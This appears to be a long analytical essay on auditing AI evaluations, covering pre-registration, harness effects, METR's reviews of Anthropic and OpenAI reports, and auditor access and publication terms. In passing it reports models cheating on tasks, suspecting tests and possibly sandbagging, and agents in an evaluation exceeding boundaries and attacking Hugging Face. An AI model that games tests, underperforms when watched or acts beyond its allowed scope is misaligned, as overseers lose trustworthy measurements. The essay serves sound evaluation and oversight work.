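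The hacks were more persistent on the peer reviews, recurring 26% of the time, although only 12% of all usable results reached the threshold. The basic prompt with ten reviews at once had false alarm rates of 3%, 3% and 13% on three models released in succession, two from Anthropic and one from Google. Waiting for a new model doesn't help much if it shares the old model's weakness.

The study also departed slightly from its plan. The seven hacks in the registered test came from GPT 5.4, which wasn't on the registered list of earlier models because it had come out only shortly before. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. If they had used the previous release, GPT 5.3 Chat, there would have been five hacks, and all five would have failed on Grok 4.20, so the change didn't make the result look better.

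The protection comes from committing to a configuration in advance. Newer models aren't much safer in themselves, so simply waiting for one without registering anything does little. Four of the six later models could be hacked by at least one configuration. Five of the 22 combinations of task and configuration hacked Grok 4.20, and only one of those five had also hacked GPT 5.4. Anyone free to search would have found the other four.

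Thomas and colleagues also checked whether the method hides real effects. They resampled the food diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, and the next model detected this about as often as a repeat test on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a mean of 14.5 days for an eligible model (median 10.3).

In a safety audit, the developer could tune its harness on the previous model, then register its plan before it finishes training the new one. This would prevent it from adjusting the harness until the new model got the score the developer wanted. But the developer also controls the training, so it could fit the model to the plan, for example by training it to refuse the registered tasks. The auditor could reduce this risk by keeping the tasks secret.

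Applying this method to danger tests may produce scores that are too low, which is the error an auditor should worry about most. If a prompt that hacks one model often fails on the next, a prompt that brings out one model's hacking ability may fail on the next too. To deal with this, a plan could allow a fixed amount of time to adapt the harness to the new model, using practice tasks that don't count towards the score.

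### Objections from language research

NLP researchers have argued about whether to adopt pre-registration. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) recommends it and proposes lists of questions for different kinds of study. It also favours registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replies with an invented dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic.

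The sceptic worries that pre-registration would favour confirmatory work, which tests a stated hypothesis, over exploratory work, which looks for something new. Many researchers want to find out what a model can do and can't predict what they will find. If registered studies earn more respect, supervisors may steer students towards safe questions. The supporter answers that exploratory work only has to be labelled honestly, and would welcome more confirmatory studies. Søgaard and colleagues add that researchers should be able to relabel a registered study as exploratory if their plans change.

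An auditor needs both registered tests and unplanned exploration. If an auditor departs from the plan and finds that the model can break into a company network, the finding matters even though it was unplanned. An unplanned search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of safety, because nobody can tell how hard the auditor looked. The auditor could therefore use a registered test for the claim that the model is below the pass mark and set aside some time for exploration.

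Another objection is that people can register after they know the results. Language researchers often reuse public datasets, so they can look at the data first and register whichever hypothesis fits. They can also find an old paper that predicted their result and present its hypothesis as their starting point. The supporter suggests registering before anyone collects the data. The sceptic replies that this would allow only one registered study per dataset, and the supporter says that more new test data would be good.

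Vaccaro would require researchers to declare their pilot tests and confirm that they haven't begun collecting data. They can lie, but a written record makes lying riskier. Thomas and colleagues have a stronger safeguard, because anyone can compare a plan's date with a model's public release date. But a developer has its own model long before release, so an auditor would have to compare the plan's date with the company's internal records, or receive the plan before training ends.

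Someone could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes plans public. An auditor who receives every plan directly from the developer would need these safeguards less.

The sceptic also argues that language research moves too quickly for pre-registration, since experiments are cheap and other researchers soon correct mistakes. Vaccaro cites a similar argument from the economist John Horton and his co-authors, who doubt the value of registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make registration more useful, because researchers can easily try one version after another. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say from experience that writing a plan adds little work.

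The time it takes to write a plan is a more serious problem for auditors who have only a few days with a model, but they could reuse the plan from the previous model and record what they change. The argument that others will correct mistakes is weaker for danger tests, though, because outsiders usually can't rerun a confidential test.

The sceptic in the dialogue argues that people who have publicly predicted a result may become more attached to it, and so more tempted to manipulate the analysis. No one in the dialogue really answers this. A company that has announced it expects its model to be safe would face the same temptation. Agreeing in advance on what each result will mean leaves the company less room to reinterpret a bad one, but the company could still quietly interfere with the test.

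Søgaard and colleagues recommend pre-registration only for confirmatory research where society can tolerate little risk of error, such as legal or medical decision support. Their main concern is that checks against false findings also suppress true ones and slow researchers down, which isn't worth it when mistakes do little harm. A mistaken claim that a model is below the danger level for cyberattacks could do serious harm, so tests for such dangers would qualify even under their narrower proposal.

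## Reviewing the developer's method or designing a separate test

A developer and an auditor can agree on a plan only if the auditor is involved before there are results. Financial auditors usually start later. By the time they examine a bank's accounts, the bank has already estimated how many of its loans will default. The bank chose the data, method and assumptions for that estimate and may prefer a low figure, and nobody can yet check the estimate against actual defaults.

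The PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, allows three approaches to auditing such estimates in its standard *AS 2501*. Auditors can use them separately or in combination. The IAASB's international standard, *ISA 540 (Revised)*, has the same three approaches, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

| Approach | What a financial auditor does | Counterpart for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
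| Test the company's process | Examines the method, data and assumptions behind the estimate | A methodology review of the tasks, harness, exclusions, statistic and pass mark |
| Develop an independent expectation | Makes an estimate and compares it with the company's | A separate test of the same claim |
| Use later events | Checks what has happened since, such as how many borrowers repaid | Looking at what people have done with the model since its release |

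A bare rerun of the developer's test doesn't fit any of these rows. A financial auditor may use the company's own methods, data or assumptions to form an expectation, but both standards then require the auditor to evaluate them as thoroughly as in a review of the company's process. The auditor in the running example used the developer's tasks, harness and pass mark without evaluating any of them. The checks in ISA 540 include whether the calculation is accurate, but also whether the method is appropriate and whether the choice of method suggests bias.

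AS 2501 directs auditors to the assumptions that matter most, such as those where a small change greatly affects the estimate and those that a company could skew in its own favour. The developer's harness meets both criteria, since a better one raises the score by up to 5 points and the developer benefits from a weak one. If a company knows that other methods would give a very different figure, the auditor must also find out why it chose its method. An auditor of an AI evaluation could similarly ask which other harnesses the developer tried and what the model scored with them.

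The auditor's expectation can be a range, but the PCAOB requires that it contain only reasonable outcomes. Otherwise, the auditor could agree with almost any company's estimate by making the range wide enough. For the hacking test, the range from all 72 versions (12% to 26%) includes the developer's 14%, but the range from the versions with the strongest prompt and harness (21% to 26%) doesn't.

Seeing the company's figure first can also bias auditors. The PCAOB's staff guidance *Audit Focus* warns that they may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. An auditor who knows that the developer reported 14% may stop improving the harness once the model scores 15%, but would have kept looking for faults if the developer had reported 30%.

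Later events are useful because they don't depend on anybody's test design. But they become less relevant as circumstances change, and an auditor who works before a model's release has none to examine. They can also be harder to interpret for AI than for lending, where a bank eventually finds out how many borrowers defaulted. If nobody uses a model for a serious cyberattack within six months of its release, the model may be unable to help with one, or nobody capable may have tried.

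### METR's review of a staff survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers the danger that AI models could carry out research and development (R&D) by themselves, speeding up some technical fields enough to upset the balance of power between countries. Anthropic rated this risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't very close to doing so, and that AI research would serve as an early indicator for other fields.

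Anthropic's tests alone could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. On one set of tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 mark below which Anthropic would have ruled this out. The mark came from the task designer's judgement. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with improvements to its tools and harness. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed there was.

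METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examines how Anthropic arrived at that result. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions and some details of its later conversations with staff.

METR's most basic objection is to the survey's answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have chosen it whether they each put the chance at 1% or at 45%. The survey could therefore show at most that staff considered the outcome less likely than not, and could not show that the risk is very low.

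The wording may also have nudged people towards that answer. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling in or out ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter protections. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR doesn't think mentioning the survey's purpose was inappropriate, but suspects it made staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's abilities.

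Even so, five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent direct messages to only these five to clarify what they meant. According to Anthropic, they either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Some people may well have misread the question, but this follow-up could correct only the misreadings that made the model look more capable, much like inspecting only the hacking tasks that the model solved. METR adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think Anthropic pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

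One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review, but dropped it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

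METR also considered 16 people a small sample, and doubted that staff could judge the matter accurately no matter how many Anthropic asked. It had found in its own randomised trials that people are poor judges of how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about the most a model could do from people who had spent little time with it.

A perfect survey would still have left gaps in Anthropic's argument. METR pointed out that progress might become dangerously fast even if no model had entirely replaced a researcher, for example if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI research would be an early indicator for other fields, though METR thought this likely.

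METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate, and that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report alone. It agreed with the rating because of other evidence. METR had run its own tests of the model, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a risky field of science. Unpublished material from Anthropic, including examples of the model's mistakes, also helped, but was not enough by itself.

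In accounting terms, METR tested the company's process, found it inadequate, and relied instead on its own measurements and later events. This worked because Anthropic had already released the model. If METR had reviewed the same report before the release, it might have had to reject the conclusion. The lack of public reports is also weaker evidence about AI companies' internal research, where automation could begin long before outsiders heard of it.

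METR had relied on later events once before, in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work (METR, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

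### What repeating the survey would have missed

Suppose an auditor had sent Anthropic's questionnaire to another 16 staff members and, like Anthropic, followed up only with those who gave higher answers. The result might again have been that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Without the follow-up, perhaps another five would have chosen a higher answer, and the auditor would at least have learned that the published result depended on the follow-up conversations. An auditor who recounted the original answers could have found the missing reply if Anthropic had supplied the individual responses and not just the total.

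None of these checks would have shown whether staff who answered "<50%" meant 45% or 1%, and neither would surveying a thousand people. Repeating the survey would also have kept the title, the introduction and the assumption that only full automation is dangerous.

METR found these problems by reading the questions, and most of its remedies would take little effort. It suggested adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage. It also recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and a description of how long each person had used the model. Anthropic could supplement the survey by tracking figures such as spending on AI research and gains in algorithmic efficiency.

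Companies may depend more on this kind of evidence as models outgrow their tests. According to Webull (2026), Anthropic's August risk report rated the danger from automated R&D as "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements.

### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests

METR reviewed the survey after Anthropic had published the result. Reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got involved early enough to change the test. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it and train it further, including for harmful purposes. Before releasing it in August 2025, OpenAI trained malicious versions to find out how dangerous the model could become in biology and cybersecurity, as *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes.

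OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains why the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it. Few organisations other than the large developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such training, so a weaker outside attempt probably wouldn't have shown the worst case. That is a fair reason, but the decision meant that outsiders had to judge the training from documents.

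The reviewers were METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They read a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on another model, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) describes the scope as intentionally narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations about catastrophic risk that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests, and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

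The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model's documentation that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted 9 of these as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8. The difference may come from a request about danger thresholds that METR considered only partly met.

Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which models find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not on this one. A model's ProtocolQA result might therefore decide whether OpenAI classed it as "High" capability, the level the company was trying to rule out. METR asked for extra checks on the test. The earlier version turned out to overestimate performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. OpenAI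 also trained the malicious biology model on more faulty procedures and added a similar test based on unpublished procedures. An auditor who had only rerun the old ProtocolQA would have repeated the overestimate.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and published its reasons.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|
| On every test, let the model make several attempts and keep the best | It had partly done this elsewhere and expected little further gain |
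| Drop ProtocolQA from the danger thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly | The test measured something that no other test did |
| Estimate how much an open model could add where closed models refuse to answer | Closed models had hardly refused the harmless stand-in tasks, so the comparison would reveal little |

The first refusal is the hardest to judge from outside, because "little further gain" is a prediction about results nobody had collected. The second refusal seems right, since dropping an imperfect test without a replacement would have left a gap.

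The most important disagreement was about the criteria for classing a model as High. METR asked OpenAI to state them clearly, including which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it decides by "a holistic process" that takes into account test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. Undisclosed thresholds can help a company stick to its own plan, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

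OpenAI's results show how much the choice of baseline matters. On a multiple-choice test of practical biology knowledge, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert score (63%), but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). On the test with unpublished procedures, OpenAI used the 80th percentile as its indicative threshold, and all the models fell short. Every model would have passed the multiple-choice test if OpenAI had used the same threshold there.

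The gpt-oss reviewers improved the test more than METR could improve Anthropic's survey, but they had less freedom to question what the results meant. METR notes that OpenAI asked it to judge only whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were valid. OpenAI also didn't ask it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Readers who learn that outsiders reviewed the method also need to know what the reviewers were free to question.

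### Two scores for one model

Methodology reviewers can find a weak harness but can't tell what the model would have scored with a better one. Someone has to run a separate test to find out, and its designer also has to choose a harness.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score reflects how few actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize used a harness without tools or special features so that it could treat all companies' models alike.

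OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 test harness after its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the game record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which summarizes earlier material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so it could reasonably say that the original harness tested a version of the model that its customers don't encounter.

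In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives results for ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and for a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
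| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, and the higher score cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Reasoning effort makes a large difference with the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter, so the choice of harness also changes what a reader would conclude about reasoning effort.

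ARC Prize defends both choices. With the Standard harness, a difference between two companies' models is more likely to come from the models, because each has the same interface and must decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize believes that a future AI with human-level generality should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built, but outsiders can't read the reasoning the model carries from one move to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

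People can still confuse scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, the gap is 55 points, not 92.

In a further trial, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built mapping and planning tools for individual games. ARC Prize cautions that this trial measures the model and its tools together, while the people ARC Prize had tested had no such help. This difference matters when comparing the model with human puzzle-solvers, but it would be a poor reason to remove the tools in the running example, because a real attacker would have them.

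### Could outsiders fail to bring out a model's abilities?

Developers can object that outsiders know their models less well and will therefore under-elicit them, or fail to bring out abilities the models have. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) makes this case at length. It calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure" because the score then doesn't measure the ability the evaluator is making a claim about.

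OpenAI advises evaluators to choose the harness according to the claim they are testing. To show what a system can do, they should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget a capable user would have. To compare systems, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use either the same harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack the relevant kind of attacker could manage.

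The playbook's examples suggest that test design can affect the results. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated computer networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability. The institute's testers also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards. The harness kept a successful trick in place from one message to the next, which a tester typing prompts one at a time might have missed.

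OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores on general tests such as ARC-AGI-3, so outsiders should examine its complaints about them with some care. The advice is more credible for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a better harness tends to make the developer's model look more dangerous. By OpenAI's standard, the clumsy harness in the running example is a measurement failure whether a developer or an outside auditor uses it.

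An auditor who accepts the developer's help with elicitation may miss the same things the developer does. OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on getting the most from its models and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex. It calls Codex a "common floor", which is the right way to use it. An auditor can run the developer's recommended harness, then try to get a higher score with their own and report both. If the developer's harness scores higher, the developer can't blame the auditor's harness for the result.

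Stronger elicitation can't fix every faulty score. A model may get credit by cheating, refuse to answer, or remember tasks from its training. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from cheating. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release, and found little sign that it deliberately did badly. But in 52% of those samples, the model's reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. OpenAI wants evaluators to publish checks for these problems next to the score. Including them in developers' own reports would help readers just as much.

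### Comparable tests

Another objection to separate tests is that their results can't be compared. If every auditor writes new tasks and builds a new harness, the difference between a score of 24% for one company's model and 15% for another's may come more from the auditors' tests than from the models. OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as a case where a fixed set-up is right. METR applies the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses to each group of models, and it retested models when it moved to new testing software and added tasks.

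Developers' own scores are also hard to compare, because developers run the same benchmark differently. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and averaged four attempts at each, while other companies have used the full set and different numbers of attempts. Readers often compare such scores without noticing these differences.

One proposed remedy is for independent organisations to run all the tests whose scores companies report when they launch a model. A company would hand over a near-final model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The outside organisation would run them by a standard method and commit to publishing the results. If the company preferred its own tools, the organisation would run the tests with both those tools and the standard method. Supporters compare this to the independent crash tests that European carmakers have faced since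 1997.

A standard method would deal with many of the differences between companies' methods, and ARC Prize's two columns show that publishing both versions is practical. But a standard method can spread an error to every company it covers, as New York's official format may do for audits of hiring software. If companies choose which tests to request, they can still leave out the ones they expect to do badly on. A standard test works best for comparing models, and auditors should be free to depart from it when checking a specific claim about danger.

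Auditors can also design one assessment and apply it to several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR chose which risk to assess, so it didn't have to accept each company's account of the danger.

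Comparability matters less in the running example than it would in a ranking, because the developer claims that one model is below a danger level. The auditor can test this claim without knowing how other models would perform.

### Explaining a gap between two tests

Suppose the auditor writes 100 hacking tasks, builds a better harness, and finds that the model solves 24 of them. The auditor could not yet conclude that the developer was wrong. If all the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference between the developer's 14% and the auditor's 24% is 5.5 points, so a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if the two tests were equally hard for the model.

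To find out where the gap comes from, the auditor can run each harness on each set of tasks several times. The averages might look like this.

| | Developer's harness | Auditor's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's tasks | 14% | 19% |
| Auditor's tasks | 19% | 24% |

Here, half the gap comes from the harness and half from the tasks. The developer can't easily defend its harness, since a capable attacker would use the better one. It has a stronger argument about the tasks, because the auditor's may be easier and the developer chose the 20% pass mark for its own tasks. The two sides would have to read the tasks to settle which are more like real attacks. But even if the developer wins that argument, its model scores 19% on its own tasks with the better harness, which is too close to 20% to support the claim that the model is below the danger level. The test doesn't show that the model is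 above that level either.

If the auditor's separate test had instead given 13%, its agreement with the developer's result would be more reassuring than the 15% from the rerun, as long as the two tests were different. For example, an auditor who wrote new tasks but kept the developer's harness has checked only the tasks.

The auditor could also find less ability than the developer did. If the developer had reported 24% and the auditor 14%, the higher figure would normally count for more in a danger test, because a model can fail a task for many reasons unrelated to its ability. The auditor should then check whether the model cheated in the developer's test or had seen the tasks before. If it did neither, and the two sets of tasks were about equally hard, the most likely explanation is that the auditor under-elicited the model.

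## Access, contract terms and disclosure

To compare two harnesses on two sets of tasks, the auditor in the running example needs the developer's harness and tasks, and enough time with the right version of the model. The developer usually decides whether the auditor gets them. The table shows what an auditor needs to depart from each inherited choice, and why a developer might hesitate to provide it.

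| Inherited choice | What the auditor needs | What the developer might worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | The result of every attempt at every task, and permission to run more attempts | Very little, since results needn't reveal the tasks |
| Dropped tasks | All 120 tasks, the reason for each exclusion, and the model's results on the 20 | Tasks could leak into training data or help attackers |
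| Choice of run or version | A log of every run, including abandoned ones | Rivals could learn how the company develops its models |
| Harness | The developer's code, and the permission and computing power to run a different harness | Trade secrets, and a stronger harness doing damage outside the test |
| Scoring | Full transcripts, including the model's reasoning | Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning |
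| Significance procedure | The numbers 14 and 100, and a family label for each task | Very little |
| Pass mark | Dated documents showing when and why the developer chose it | The documents may reveal disagreements within the company |
| Model version | A way to check that the tested model is the released one | Theft, if the auditor receives the model itself |

The task-by-task results and family labels are among the most useful and least sensitive items, so a developer can't easily cite security as a reason to withhold the pass/fail results.

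Documents and data don't cover everything an auditor needs to know. If the developer's engineers looked for faults mainly in the tasks the model had solved, the auditor may find out only by talking to them. The auditor may also need to read the model's private reasoning, or examine the model's internal activity, to see whether it recognised the test and held back.

Access to one finished model can also be too narrow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and that many risks depend as much on the company's controls and procedures as on the model.

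Auditors also need time. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted for their working conditions, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. In the running example, trying all 12 combinations of prompt and harness takes 1,440 attempts. If each attempt takes an hour, the full set takes three days when the developer lets the auditor run 20 attempts at once, and 12 days when it allows only five. In the second case, an auditor with SecureBio's schedule would have to test fewer harnesses.

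### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe one system. They call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for developers of frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and considers risks across the whole company.

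At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor assumes even less than at lower levels. An AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet.

A high level of assurance doesn't guarantee a good test. An AAL-4 auditor could be certain that the model solved 14 of the 100 tasks and that the developer honestly believed the other 20 were faulty, but still count only the model's first attempts. The grades of independence that Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed have the same gap. Brundage and colleagues address it with a separate principle that auditors should set the metrics and criteria themselves and be able to change the scope of an audit when they find something unexpected.

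An auditor can follow that principle only if the contract allows it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for an auditor who asks for less. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Several of the coauthors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which negotiate these contracts, so they know the problem well but would also benefit from standard terms.

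### Who can stop publication

An auditor who departs from the developer's choices and gets a worse result also needs to be able to publish it. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, and criticised its staff survey, under a nondisclosure agreement. According to METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information, and METR could say whether it had done so. Anthropic made no redactions, but it also had a general right to veto publication because the review process was still a pilot. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions only.

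A veto can distort the public record even if companies seldom use it. Suppose auditors carry out 100 reviews, 40 of them are unfavourable, and companies block half of those. The public then sees 80 reviews, and 75% of them are favourable, compared with 60% of all 100. But if the public knows that there were 100 reviews, it can see that 20 are missing and guess that companies blocked them. Anthropic had allowed METR to say throughout that it was reviewing the report, so the public could have noticed a veto. It also let METR publish the conclusion that its evidence was inadequate.

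OpenAI had more control over METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. Readers can't tell whether the team asked for changes.

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR negotiated better terms with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company approved what METR could disclose about it, but none could veto the public report. They received a draft a week before publication for information only, although METR made minor edits after their comments. In return, METR let companies leave the pilot silently at any time before approving their disclosures, so readers can't know whether another company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the omission mattered a lot to its conclusions.

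METR also held back in ways that no contract required. It needs good relationships with the companies, so it objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Conclusions from evidence that readers can't see

Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean it as an accusation, and says he will probably choose a more neutral term. An auditor launders evidence by writing that "based on private facts, things look ok", but not by writing that the model solved 14 of 100 tasks, even though readers have to trust that number.

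A company may withhold details of its training methods to keep them from rivals, and an auditor may withhold its test questions so that developers can't train models on them.

This practice lets auditors use evidence that a company would never publish. METR based its opinion of Opus 4.6 partly on unpublished examples of the model's mistakes. A rule limiting auditors to public evidence would have made the review less accurate.

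If the counts are withheld, readers can't redo the analysis with a different method. Anyone who knows that the model solved 14 of 100 tasks can calculate the exact upper bound of 21.0% and see that it is above the pass mark. A reader who is told only that the model is "below the danger level" has to rely on the developer's statistic, formula and pass mark without seeing any of them. The auditor can often avoid this problem by keeping the tasks secret and publishing the counts, which would be of little use to an attacker.

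Buck also argues that if assessors make their best guess about information a company withholds, companies with something to hide are better off hiding it. Assuming the worst instead makes the ratings inaccurate and lets the company dismiss them. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, initially gave Google a poor security score because Google had disclosed little about its security. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible.

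The auditor doesn't have to choose between these policies for the 20 dropped tasks. A best guess would put the developer's score at about 14%, and the worst case would be 28%. The auditor can report a range of 12% to 28% and say that it is this wide because the developer withheld the results. The developer could narrow it by releasing the pass or fail result for each of the 20 tasks.

Buck also sees a conflict between getting information from companies and putting pressure on them. Ratings that make companies easy to compare encourage the worst ones to improve, but they make it riskier for a company to share its secrets with the assessor. METR deliberately avoided such comparisons in the *Frontier Risk Report*.

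### The case for limits

Developers have security and commercial reasons to restrict access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious people, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. AI companies also worry that evaluators on their premises could take secrets to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

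Testing can be dangerous. Evaluators sometimes run models with lowered safeguards to measure what they can do. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which a model's activity went beyond a test's intended boundaries. An auditor who builds a stronger hacking harness could increase this risk. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so developers need secure testing environments whether or not they give outsiders access.

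Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, penetration testers and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing some of the methods from those arrangements, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that AI systems could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

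Experience with AI summaries is mixed at best. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results "were often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, Mother Jones, 2026). If the developer also chose the AI system and its instructions, the auditor would rely on another of the developer's choices.

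### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator works inside a company for weeks or months and can see some of what its employees see. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

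In October, Anthropic began giving METR similar access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

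The publication terms are also much better than those for METR's earlier review. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can redact only narrow, predefined categories of information. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms apply only to the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, which contains only METR. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier to know which terms it worked under.

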